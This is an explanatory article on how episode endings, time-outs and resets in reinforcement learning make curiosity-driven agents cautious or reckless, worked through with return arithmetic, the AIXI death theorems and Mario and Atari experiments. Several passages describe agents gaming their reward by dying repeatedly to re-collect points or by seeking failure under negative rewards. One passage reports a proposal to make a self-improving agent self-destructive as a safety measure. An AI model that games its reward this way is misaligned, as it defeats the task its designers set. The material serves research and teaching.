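# How episode endings and resets make curious reinforcement-learning agents cautious or reckless

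## Episodes, resets and rewards for curiosity

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. In a video game, the state is roughly what the screen shows, the action is a joystick move, and the reward is usually the change in score. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

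Most training is divided into episodes. Each episode runs from a starting state to an ending, and a reset then returns the environment to a starting state, whatever the agent has done. Theoretical work often lets the agent act forever, but experimenters have only finite time, as *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) notes in describing a standard software library for such environments. Frequent resets also expose the agent to more varied experience, and *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives this as the reason for cutting even open-ended tasks into short pieces.

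A game's score is an extrinsic reward because the task supplies it. Many games give out points so rarely that an agent acting at random may never earn one, so researchers add a curiosity reward, or intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from novelty or prediction error. Some experiments drop the score and train on curiosity alone. In these experiments, the end of an episode affects the agent's reward only by changing how much novelty it can find afterward, so how endings and resets are handled directly affects which risks the agent learns to take.

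### Return, value and the one-step target

Training aims at the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction will end at the next step. With γ = 0.99, the agent then has a life expectancy of about a hundred steps, and discounting is equivalent to a small, constant risk of death that no action can change.

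The value of a state, V(s), is the return an agent expects from it under its current policy. One way to estimate it is to play on to the end of the episode, add up the discounted rewards and average over many attempts. The results vary a lot from one attempt to the next, and the method needs an end to wait for. Most modern algorithms rely on a shortcut. The return from one state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following state, so after a single step the algorithm can form a target,

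target = r + γV(next state),

and move V(s) a fraction of the way towards it. The estimate for the next state stands in for every reward that comes later. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the algorithm corrects one estimate with the help of another.

Suppose the current state has an estimated value of 5, the step gives a reward of 1, the next state has an estimated value of 8, and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. An algorithm that moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target raises it from 5 to 5.32.

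An ending changes this sum. The formal device for a permanent ending is an absorbing state, one that the agent cannot leave and that pays nothing. Since no reward can follow, its value is always 0, a point that *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) sets out in its definitions. The target shrinks to r alone. In code, the environment sends an end-of-episode signal, a flag that programmers usually name "done" and that equals 1 at an ending and 0 otherwise, and the target becomes

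target = r + (1 − done) × γV(next state).

When the flag is set, the target in the example is 1, and the estimate falls from 5 to 4.6. The step and its reward are the same as before, so the flag alone makes the estimate fall instead of rise. Over millions of steps, such updates steer the policy towards some states and away from others.

### Termination, time-out and reset

Episodes can end by termination or truncation, and both happen in the maze that Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) built in the shooter game Doom for *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. The maze has nine rooms joined by corridors, and the game's only reward is +1 for finding a vest. An episode ends when the agent finds the vest or exceeds 2,100 steps; the shortest route from the farthest room takes about 350. Finding the vest is a termination, an ending that is part of the task, as death is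 in other games. Exceeding 2,100 steps is a truncation, or time-out, because the step limit ends the episode when the agent could have kept searching. After either ending, the simulator performs a reset, a separate event that puts the agent back at a starting point.

The learning target should differ between terminations and time-outs. At a termination, Pardo and colleagues use r alone. At a time-out in a task with no natural time limit, they keep the full r + γV(next state), because the agent could still have earned rewards after the cut-off. Suppose the Doom agent reaches the time limit in a corridor near the vest, receives no reward on that step, and estimates the next state's value at 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the target is about 0.89. Code that mistakes the time-out for a termination sets the target to 0, which lowers the estimated value of a promising corridor. When the time limit is part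 of the task, a time-out is a real ending and the target is r alone. Pardo and colleagues argue that the agent must then be able to observe how much time remains. Bootstrapping at time-outs but not at true terminations has since become common enough that *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as standard practice.

Whether an episode's ending is labelled a termination or a truncation can change how much an agent gains from taking risks. Towers and colleagues describe a car that must complete a fixed number of laps as fast as possible. If the finish is a termination, the best policy may cross the line at a speed that would wreck the car a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, so it completes the laps more slowly but more safely.

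Neither form of the target includes the reset. Termination is part of the task, whereas a reset is an operation that the training code performs on the simulator. A programmer can keep the reset but hide the termination signal from the algorithm. The algorithm then treats the first state of the new episode as the ordinary successor of the state in which the agent died, so the target at death becomes r + γV(starting state).

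A curiosity return can be episodic or non-episodic. An episodic return stops at the end of the episode, so an agent that dies forfeits all later curiosity reward. A non-episodic return continues through the reset into the next episode, so an agent that dies loses only what it gives up by starting over. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, argue for the non-episodic return in simulated games, because the novelty an agent can still find may be spread over several episodes. In a third arrangement, reset-free learning, nobody returns the environment to a starting state, or does so only rarely, and the agent has to continue from whatever state its actions have led to.

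### Three ways to compute a curiosity reward

The oldest of the common recipes counts visits. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, including the present visit, the reward is

1/√n(s).

With a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, the agent gets 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimate might still be. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces the version that counts state-action pairs, β/√N(s,a) with β a constant, to work by Strehl and Littman in 2008. In environments small enough to list every state in a table, a bonus of this form strikes a near-optimal balance between exploring and using what the agent has already learned, according to *Flipping Coins to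 Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

Counting observations fails on game screens, because most images appear only once. The usual fix is to infer a pseudo-count from how much a predictor's probability for an observation rises after the predictor sees it once more. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) works through a case with four possible observations. The predictor starts each observation's tally at one, so after t observations it assigns probability (N + 1)/(t + 4) to an observation seen N times. The pseudo-count is then exactly N + 1, and the reward is 1/√(N + 1).

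A second recipe pays for failed predictions. A neural network takes the current observation and the agent's action, and predicts the next observation; the reward is the size of its error. Pathak and colleagues compute it as

(η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²,

where η sets the scale and the features are a list of numbers that another network extracts from the screen. Raw pixels serve badly here. Leaves moving in a breeze defy prediction pixel by pixel, so an agent on pixel error would go on collecting reward for watching them. Pathak and colleagues obtain their features by training a network to work out, from the images before and after a step, which action the agent took. Nothing in that exercise favours details that the agent's actions neither influence nor respond to. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use the same kind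 of squared error and compare several sources of features, among them a network with random weights that never change.

Random network distillation, the method of the other 2018 paper by Burda and Edwards, also uses a frozen random network but drops the prediction of the future. The frozen network f turns each observation x into a list of numbers that means nothing in particular. A second network, f̂, trains on the observations the agent collects and tries to reproduce those numbers. The reward is

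‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

Networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error is large for unfamiliar screens and small for familiar ones. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits, training the second network mostly on zeros plus varying numbers of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit it trained on, the smaller its error on fresh images of it. Because f always gives the same output for the same input, chance events in the game do not make its output impossible to learn.

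None of the three rewards can be negative, because a squared error is never below zero and neither is 1/√n. Both 2018 papers divide their rewards by a running standard deviation, which doesn't change their sign. The sign matters when the end of an episode is given a value of zero. Positive rewards then make every further step worth taking, which pushes the agent to prolong the episode (survival bias), while negative rewards push it to end the episode early (termination bias). Curiosity rewards of these kinds can therefore cause only survival bias.

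The other shared property is that the rewards shrink with familiarity; in the words of the large-scale study, "what is new and novel becomes old and boring with time". For visit counts this is true by construction. For the two methods that use networks it is a tendency with known exceptions:

- Random outcomes keep the error of a next-observation model high however long training lasts, a weakness that *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) attributes to the original 1991 form of the reward. The standard illustration is a television showing static. Viteri and colleagues prove a related point for an agent paid for surprise: on their test machine, the best policy at every discount factor keeps a random display running even though the agent already has the exact rule behind it.
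- Networks forget. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) reports the prediction error at an agent's starting point over the course of training. With resets at a fixed interval of 200 steps the error kept falling. Without resets it rose, because the model was no longer training on that spot, and it also rose when the episodes grew gradually longer.
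- Nobody has a formula for how fast the reward from random network distillation falls with repeated visits. It depends on the details of training, as *Flipping Coins* points out.

The second exception touches resets directly. A starting point is dull to the agent partly because resets keep bringing the agent back to it.

### Why the caution needs explaining

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents without the game score, a penalty for dying or an end-of-episode signal, and the agents still learned to avoid dying. Their explanation is that death returns the agent to the beginning of the game, which it has seen many times and predicts well, so it earns little curiosity reward there. Most later discussion repeats this explanation. It assumes that a reset follows every death, that the starting area has become familiar, and that the return includes rewards received after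 the reset.

Caution in this setting is a description of behaviour and implies no fear. An agent is cautious when it declines a gamble that risks ending the episode, and reckless when it accepts such gambles readily. Take a jump that fails with probability p and otherwise reaches an unexplored room. Leaving aside the rewards on the way, an agent that acts on its value estimates will jump if

(1 − p) × V(new room) + p × V(after death) > V(staying put).

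The agent learns to estimate the first and last of these values through ordinary training. The middle one depends on how the programmer chose to handle episode endings, and two agents with identical curiosity rewards can treat the same jump differently for that reason alone.

Several kinds of evidence help test whether curious agents are cautious because the starting area is boring. Calculating the return shows how much an agent loses by dying under each way of treating the end of an episode. Game experiments test whether curious agents behave accordingly, and some of them change the agent's memory or where it restarts. Other studies leave curiosity out and vary only the ending or the time limit. Research code shows which treatment programmers chose, sometimes without reporting it. Work on reset-free learning removes the resets that the explanation depends on.

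## What dying costs the agent under each convention

Whether a risky jump is worth taking depends partly on the value after death, which the programmer's treatment of endings determines. Write V for the value of staying put, W for the value of the room beyond the jump, and D for the value that the algorithm credits once the agent has died. Dying moves the agent from V to D, so the price of death is

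V − D.

### The break-even risk

If the jump kills with probability p, the agent takes it when (1 − p)W + pD > V. Moving p to one side gives

p < (W − V)/(W − D).

The same condition can also show the price of death directly:

p/(1 − p) < (W − V)/(V − D).

The agent takes a risk only if the odds of dying are no higher than the gain from success divided by the loss from death. If it stands to gain 50 and lose 100, it accepts at most one death for every two successes.

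Suppose the agent is at the edge of what it has explored, where each step still brings a curiosity reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, staying there forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so V = 100. The unexplored room beyond the jump has W = 150, or 1.5 per step. A successful jump therefore gains 50, and the rest of the calculation depends on D.

The example simplifies by treating the reward as constant, although curiosity rewards fade, and by not discounting the gamble's outcome for the time the jump takes. The missing discount matters little for a short jump. If the jump takes one step and gives the usual reward of 1, the break-even risk stays the same. If it takes ten unrewarded steps, W and D both shrink by a factor of 0.904, and with D = 0 the break-even risk drops from 0.33 to 0.26. The fading reward matters more, and it changes how cautious the agent is over the course of training.

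### Four treatments of what follows death

Under an episodic return, D = 0, so the agent loses all of V when it dies. It accepts the jump only if p is below 50/150, or about 0.33.

Under a non-episodic return, D is the value of the starting state. Suppose the way back from the start to the frontier takes k steps and gives no reward because the agent already knows it. Each step discounts the frontier's value V by a factor of γ, so D = γᵏV. For k = 100, D is 36.6 and the break-even risk is 0.44. For k = 10, D is 90.4 and the agent accepts a risk of up to 0.84, or about five deaths per success.

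In the extreme case, the reset puts the agent back beside the frontier, as it would if the training code saved the game there. D is then close to V, so the agent loses almost nothing by dying. If dying sets the agent back a single step, the break-even risk is 0.98. If the agent loses no steps, it takes any jump with some chance of success.

If an episode ends permanently, with no reset, the agent can earn no more reward. The true D is therefore 0, and the calculation is the same as for the episodic return.

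| After death | D | Price of death | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return stops at the ending | 0 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Reset, 100 unrewarded steps back | 36.6 | 63.4 | 0.44 |
| Reset, 10 unrewarded steps back | 90.4 | 9.6 | 0.84 |
| Restart one step from the frontier | 99 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Permanent end | 0 | 100 | 0.33 |

An agent that dies and walks back can attempt the same jump again. This raises the value of jumping but does not change the break-even risk. Let U be the value of jumping on every return to the frontier. Then U = (1 − p)W + pγᵏU, and U exceeds V under the same condition as before. At p = 0.4 and k = 100, for instance, one attempt is worth 104.6 and unlimited attempts are worth 105.4, compared with 100 for staying put.

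The discount factor has more influence. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies V and W by ten, which leaves the episodic threshold at 0.33. But the agent now loses only a tenth of V to the 100-step walk back, so the non-episodic threshold rises from 0.44 to 0.84. Burda and colleagues used both discount factors for curiosity in their random network distillation experiments, so two agents that ignore the ending can still differ a good deal in how much risk they should take.

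### Carrying a policy from a world with resets to one without

D = 0 under both the episodic return, where it is a convention, and the permanent end, where it is a fact about the world. If an agent learns under the convention D = γᵏV and then acts where death is final, its value estimates will be wrong because they still include the reward it used to collect after a reset.

An agent trained with a walk back of 100 steps estimates the value of a jump with p = 0.4 as 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 36.6 = 104.6, so it jumps. Without a reset the jump is worth only 0.6 × 150 = 90, and staying would have been better. The mistake is much larger with a walk back of 10 steps. The agent then accepts a jump with p = 0.8 because it estimates the value as 102.4, when the jump is worth 30 without a reset.

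Repetition makes this worse. In training, an agent that makes five jumps at p = 0.4 dies twice on average and has to do some walking. Without resets, it has about an 8% chance of surviving all five. Each jump was worth taking in training, and the policy takes too much risk only because the reset is gone.

Even D = 0 can understate the loss, because it includes only the rewards that the agent forgoes. Unless the designer adds a penalty, smashing the robot and switching it off safely count as the same loss.

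### When the frontier grows dull or the restart is new

Exploring changes both V and D. Suppose the frontier's reward falls from 1 to 0.25 per step, as a visit-count reward does by its sixteenth visit. V falls to 25, while the room beyond the jump, still unseen, keeps its value of 150. The break-even risk rises from 0.33 to 0.83 under the episodic return, and from 0.44 to 0.89 with a reset and 100 steps back. On the hundredth visit, when the reward is 0.1 per step, the break-even risks are 0.93 and 0.96. The agent becomes less cautious because it has less to lose, not because the reset has stopped mattering.

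The agent's boldness depends on the frontier's value relative to the room's, so it becomes bolder only when the curiosity reward shrinks faster in the room than at the frontier. If the reward shrank everywhere by the same factor, V, W and D would all shrink together and the break-even risk would not change. Dividing all rewards by a running standard deviation, as both 2018 papers do, leaves the break-even risk unchanged for the same reason.

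The way back also matters. So far it has paid nothing, which is the extreme form of the claim that the starting area is boring. Let it pay ε per step instead, and let the frontier pay ρ. Then

V − D = (ρ − ε)(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

Under a non-episodic return, the loss from dying is the shortfall in reward per step, summed over the walk back. With ρ = 1, ε = 0.5 and k = 100, the loss falls from 63.4 to 31.7, and the agent accepts a risk of up to 0.61. When the frontier is as familiar as the start, ρ equals ε and the loss is zero. An agent that is cautious because the start is boring therefore loses that caution if nothing new is left at the frontier.

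The agent can also gain by dying. If the restart yields ε = 1.5 and the frontier yields 1, D is 131.7, and the agent does better to die than to stay. This can happen in a game that builds a fresh level at every reset. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues described death as a transition "to be avoided only if it is boring". The formula agrees, since the agent loses by dying when the restart is less rewarding than the frontier and gains when it is more rewarding.

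Yin, Wen and colleagues locate the tipping point exactly for a simple class of tasks. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a task without chance events in which every step pays the same positive reward r. An agent that survives n steps and then reaches an ending worth D has the return

r/(1 − γ) − γⁿ(r/(1 − γ) − D).

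The bracketed term is the return the agent loses by dying, and γⁿ discounts that loss by the number of steps until death. At D = 0, a death 100 steps away lowers the frontier agent's current discounted return by 36.6. If D is below r/(1 − γ), a larger n raises the return, so the agent prefers longer episodes. If D is above r/(1 − γ), the agent heads for the nearest ending. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is 100, which is V.

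Yin and colleagues conclude that the terminal value, D, is a setting to tune and that zero is not inherently neutral. In their smallest example, an agent can either finish with a reward of −1 or circle between two states, with a reward of −1 on one leg and γ on the other. With D = 0, circling forever has a discounted value of 0 and finishing has a value of −1, so the agent never finishes, even though its undiscounted loss grows without limit. Setting D to 2/γ raises the value of finishing to 1, which is higher than the value of circling.

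Dying may also bring its own reward. Burda and colleagues plotted the random-network bonus over one long episode of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, and found spikes at several moments when the agent lost a life. If the agent receives a bonus b when it dies, D increases by b. In the example with 100 steps back, b would have to exceed 63.4 to make dying attractive, and would have to stay above that each time the agent died again, although such bonuses shrink with repetition. The bonus is therefore more likely to reduce an agent's caution early in training than to reverse it.

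### Alice and the secret room

In the paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues defend the non-episodic return with the example of Alice, a video game player who suspects that a tricky manoeuvre leads to a secret room. Trying it will probably end in a game over, but success would greatly reward her curiosity. If Alice were modelled as an agent with an episodic return, she would expect a future return of exactly zero after a game over, which might make her "overly risk averse". They argue that her real loss is the time spent replaying the beginning, which she presumably finds less interesting by now.

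Under the non-episodic convention, dying costs the agent V − D, where V is the value of staying alive and D is the value of the starting state. If a manoeuvre kills the agent four times in ten and the way back from the start takes 100 steps, the agent declines it under the episodic convention and tries it under the non-episodic one. In Burda and colleagues' experiments, agents found more rooms when the curiosity return continued through the reset.

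The episodic agent is "overly" cautious when judged by the novelty it gathers over the whole of training. It makes no error by its own measure, because it maximises the novelty it can find within a single life. Its caution is excessive only because the simulator always resets without penalty, which the agent's return ignores. Burda and colleagues rightly limit their claim to simulated environments. Alice risks only a game character, whereas someone exploring a real cave, with no reset, faces something closer to D = 0.

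Hiding the end of an episode from the agent also makes experiments easier to interpret. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 at death is enough to produce a high score in the game Breakout. An agent trained this way has no curiosity and scores well because surviving longer means breaking more bricks. If researchers leave the end-of-episode signal in place, a curious agent has the same bias toward survival, and they cannot tell how much of its score came from exploration. Removing the signal removes the bias, though the agent can still learn something about the task from the reset, since designers decide where a dead player starts again.

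### Why the score has to stop at game over

Burda and colleagues argue that the score return should stop at the reset, even if the curiosity return runs through it. Otherwise, an agent could find a reward near the start of the game, collect it, get itself killed, and repeat this indefinitely.

Suppose a coin worth 1 point lies ten steps from the start, and the agent can die at once after taking it. If the score's return runs through the reset, the cycle is worth

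γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰) = 9.6

at γ = 0.99. Playing on honestly, with a new coin every fifty steps, is worth only 1.5 from the moment the agent has taken the first coin. The price of death is 1.5 − 9.6, or about −8, so the agent kills itself on purpose. If the score's return stops at the ending, D is 0, the price of death is +1.5, and the agent plays on.

Curiosity rewards usually avoid this trap because they shrink with familiarity. The novelty of the first room wears off after a few laps, whereas the coin is worth a full point every time. But if the starting area contains something whose novelty never fades, such as a screen of random static for an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next image, the agent can keep earning reward by restarting to watch it, just as it can by restarting to collect the coin.

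Burda and colleagues can treat the two kinds of reward differently because the return is a sum of rewards. The agent learns one value estimate for the score, which stops at the ending, and another for curiosity, which continues past it, and adds the two. Dying then loses the agent all the expected score plus the curiosity reward it misses by starting over. Suppose the agent at the frontier expects 20 more points of discounted score whether it stays or reaches the new room. With a walk back of 100 steps, its loss from dying rises from 63.4 to 83.4, and the highest risk of death it accepts falls from 0.44 to 0.37. An agent that plays for both score and curiosity is therefore more careful than one that plays for curiosity alone, even if they find the same things novel.

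### Adding a constant to every reward

In an endless task with a fixed discount factor γ, adding the same constant c to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. The extra rewards sum to c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), so the value of every state rises by the same amount.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the part of a value shared by all states can be. In its example, an agent moves around a loop of three states, earning a reward of 3 on one move and 0 on the other two, so the average reward is 1 per step. At γ = 0.9 the values of the states are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. Each value includes a shared 10, which is the average reward divided by 1 − γ, and the states differ only in the remaining 1.07, −1.03 and −0.04. The shared 10 doesn't affect which action the agent chooses, because that choice depends on differences in value.

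This invariance fails when the ending is worth zero. The constant c raises V and W by c/(1 − γ), because the agent keeps collecting it while alive, but D stays at 0. The loss from dying therefore changes by c/(1 − γ), which is 100c at γ = 0.99. The table applies several constants to the frontier example. The last column assumes a non-episodic return in which the agent takes 100 steps to get back and collects the constant on the way.

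| Constant added | V | W | Price of death, ending worth 0 | Highest risk accepted, ending worth 0 | Highest risk accepted, return runs through the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 200 | 250 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| −0.5 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| −1 | 0 | 50 | 0 | any risk short of certain death | 0.44 |
| −2 | −100 | −50 | −100 | certain death preferred | 0.44 |

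In the last row, the agent receives −1 per step at the frontier and −0.5 per step in the new room. Dying is worth 0, which is better than either, so the agent seeks it out. If the agent's life would end after n steps anyway, the constant c changes the value lost by dying by c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which has the same sign as c/(1 − γ), the change for an endless life, but is smaller.

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, tested such a shift on a simulated double pendulum that the agent must keep balanced. The original rewards are positive, up to 10 per step, and Kobayashi subtracted 10 from each to make them negative. Twelve agents with different random seeds trained for 2,000 episodes in each condition. When the ending was worth zero, one learning algorithm averaged a return of 5,501 after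 training on the original rewards and 36 after training on the shifted ones, and a second algorithm averaged 8,662 and 36. At up to 10 points a step, an agent can earn 36 in about four steps, so the agents trained on the shifted rewards had learned to fall over.

Offsets of this kind leave the best policy unchanged only if the value after the ending shifts too. This qualifies Kobayashi's remark that, by the theory of reward shaping, they should not affect the best policy. An absorbing state that gives a reward r forever is worth r/(1 − γ), so to keep the ending's value the same relative to other states, the agent must receive the constant c on every step after death, and code that sets the value there to 0 changes the task.

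A trial on a real robot suggests that the agents did not simply need more training. The robot, five motorised joints in a chain hanging from a bar, had to swing in a coordinated way. Its reward was always negative, and the episode ended in failure when a motor drew too much current. When the value after failure was set to zero, the robot learned to reach the overcurrent as fast as it could. Kobayashi ran only three trials per method, but the behaviour agrees with the arithmetic, since ending the episode sooner avoids further negative rewards. Kobayashi proposes setting the value after an ending deliberately low, accepting some needless exploration because too high a value can teach the agent to repeat its failures.

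Kobayashi also tried ignoring the ending and using the network's own estimate for the final state. With one algorithm this worked fairly well for both positive and negative rewards, but with the other the pendulum failed for both. This estimate differs from the D = γᵏV of a non-episodic return because the algorithm gets no data on what follows the final state, so it cannot correct the estimate. Burda and colleagues used the first state of the next episode in the target, which lets experience correct D.

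When a reward function is learned from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour of equal length, the preferences don't determine the constant, because adding any constant to the reward at each step changes both totals equally. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that in tasks of varying length, this arbitrary constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable. It suggests including the time after termination as an endless run of zero-reward steps, which fixes the constant relative to the zero reward after the episode ends.

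In endless tasks, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can disrupt learning. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), adding 100 to every reward caused catastrophic failure for almost every combination of task and algorithm, and subtracting 100 had similar effects. A network that must first learn a huge shared value can lose the small differences that matter for choosing actions. Naik and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward, which makes their methods unaffected by any offset in an endless task. But where an ending is worth zero, this subtraction is itself an offset that can change the penalty for dying. In the frontier example, where the average reward is 1, it produces the row for −1, in which dying carries no penalty.

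### Death as missing probability in an idealised agent

The dependence on the sign of rewards appears even without neural networks. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a version of it for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, and for related agents. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, so results about it concern the logic of reward maximisation rather than any actual machine.

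The probabilities that such an agent assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop producing output and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a chance of death. If the probabilities of all possible next observations sum to 0.9, there is a chance of 0.1 that no observation comes and the agent never acts again. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward maximiser values death exactly as it would value entering an absorbing state with reward 0. In the notation of the frontier example, D = 0 therefore follows from the formalism rather than from a programmer's choice.

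Two theorems describe an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some available action has a value other than zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one exists. Moving rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues call this reversal surprising because shifting or stretching the rewards ordinarily doesn't change a reward maximiser's choices. The theorems cover only certain death, but the break-even formula extends the same reasoning to actions that might kill the agent.

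Martin and colleagues also tentatively suggest that a designer could use the reversal by making all rewards negative, so that an agent capable enough to destroy itself would do so before it improved itself to a dangerous level. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk.

Hutter himself later questioned the reading of missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next and judging each policy by the worst continuation that the agent's beliefs allow. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the resulting value matches the older one with D = 0.

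The two readings of missing probability, as death or as ignorance, can favor different actions. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 is safe and pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 and ends the interaction with probability ½. Rewards at step t have weight 2⁻ᵗ. If an ending is worth nothing, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If the missing probability means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 per step, because that is the lowest reward in this environment. The value of always choosing action 2 then works out to 4/3, so the agent takes the risk. On this second reading, the value of an ending shifts with the rewards, so subtracting a constant from all of them would no longer make death attractive. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

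Martin and colleagues also examine what an agent learns about a danger that it has so far survived. An agent might start with even odds between two hypotheses that differ only in that, under one of them, each step kills with probability 0.1. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the deadly hypothesis by 0.9, so after fifty steps they are about 1 to 200. Only dying would be evidence for the deadly hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows goes to zero, whatever the true chance is. AIXI can keep believing that a cliff is deadly only while it stays away from the edge.

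Resets let a game-playing agent avoid this bias. Its algorithm keeps training after every death, so its data include fatal jumps as well as successful ones, and its estimate of p can approach the true value. The same resets also reduce what the agent loses by dying.

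## Game experiments with no score and no end-of-episode signal

By the arithmetic so far, a curious agent should avoid death whenever the restart offers less novelty than its current position. Researchers observed curious agents avoiding death in two video game studies, published in 2017 and 2018 with three authors in common. They trained agents without the game's score in both studies. They also hid the end-of-episode signal in the second study but probably not in the first, which limits what the first result can support.

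### Mario with curiosity as the only reward

Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. using only their prediction-error reward. Mario can die by touching an enemy or falling into a pit. Their Doom maze has little bearing on caution because the agent cannot die there. In Mario, the agent saw the current frame and the three before it as small greyscale images, and chose among 14 joystick actions. Long jumps are hard to find by chance because they can require the same action up to twelve times in a row. The learning algorithm, A3C, trained a policy and a value estimate together on short stretches of play from twenty copies of the game.

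After training, the agent could cross more than 30% of the level. It also killed and dodged enemies, although it received no reward for this and no penalty for dying. Pathak and colleagues measured the distance but refer readers to a video for the dodging. They suggest, as "one possible reason", that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, so its curiosity saturates and it has to learn to deal with enemies to reach anything new. They did not test this explanation.

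The distances also suggest less consistent play than the headline figure does. After 1.5 million training iterations, the agent's mean distance was 711, with a standard error of 59. It got past 200 in only half of its attempts, yet past 600 in about 36%, so many attempts stopped almost at once while others went far. Pathak and colleagues do not report how the short attempts ended, so it is unclear from these figures whether the agent died early or got stuck.

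The agent's progress stopped at a pit 38% of the way through the level. Jumping it takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Pathak and colleagues point out that an agent that falls in and dies gets no information that a world exists beyond the pit. If the agent pressed the right key half the time at each of fifteen presses, it would cross about once in 32,768 tries. By the break-even formula, the gain from the far side would then have to be more than 32,000 times as large as the loss from dying. A bold agent and a timid one would both fail here, so failure at the pit is little evidence of how cautious the agent was.

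An experiment on the third level comes closer to showing the effect of boredom. Pathak and colleagues took the agent trained on Level 1 and ran it on Level 3 without further training, where it covered a mean distance of 319. They then trained it further on Level 3, again on curiosity alone, and the distance fell to 98. Their explanation is that the agent reached a point it could not pass. It had already learned to predict everything before that point, so it earned almost no curiosity reward and its policy slowly degenerated. This fits the calculation in which dying loses the agent no reward once the frontier is as familiar as the start. But a reward close to zero gives the agent almost no guidance, so it could lose its skill at jumping as easily as its reluctance to die.

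### Did the 2017 agent's return stop at death?

Pathak and colleagues do not state in their paper what value the algorithm assigned after a death, but their code offers a clue. In the accompanying notes, they say they based their A3C implementation on an open-source program, universe-starter-agent. The program's *a3c.py* file collects twenty steps of play at a time. If the episode is still running after those steps, the program uses the network's estimate for the value of the next state. If the episode has ended, it uses 0, whether the agent died or ran out of time.

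Pathak and colleagues may have changed this part of the program when they adapted it. If they kept it, their agent had an episodic curiosity return, and survival bias alone could have made it cautious, regardless of how much curiosity reward the opening of the level gave.

Two remarks make it more likely that Pathak and colleagues kept the end-of-episode signal. They write that an agent that falls into the pit dies and receives no further rewards from the environment, which amounts to an episodic return. A year later, Burda and colleagues, including Pathak, wrote that earlier experiments without extrinsic rewards had neglected the effect of the end-of-episode signal. Neither remark is proof, but the 2017 result is still poor evidence for the boring-restart explanation.

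### Fifty-four environments without the signal

Burda and colleagues tested curiosity on a much larger scale, in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated-robot tasks and two versions of a three-dimensional maze. They trained with PPO, a widely used successor to A3C, and usually ran 128 copies of each environment at once. Most of their curves average three runs with different random seeds.

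Removing the end-of-episode signal to keep survival bias out of the results takes very little programming. The code for *Dynamic Bottleneck* (2021), a later method for training Atari agents on curiosity alone, has a setting that controls whether the algorithm uses the flag marking new episodes. With the setting off, the code replaces the flag with 0 on every step, which makes the return non-episodic.

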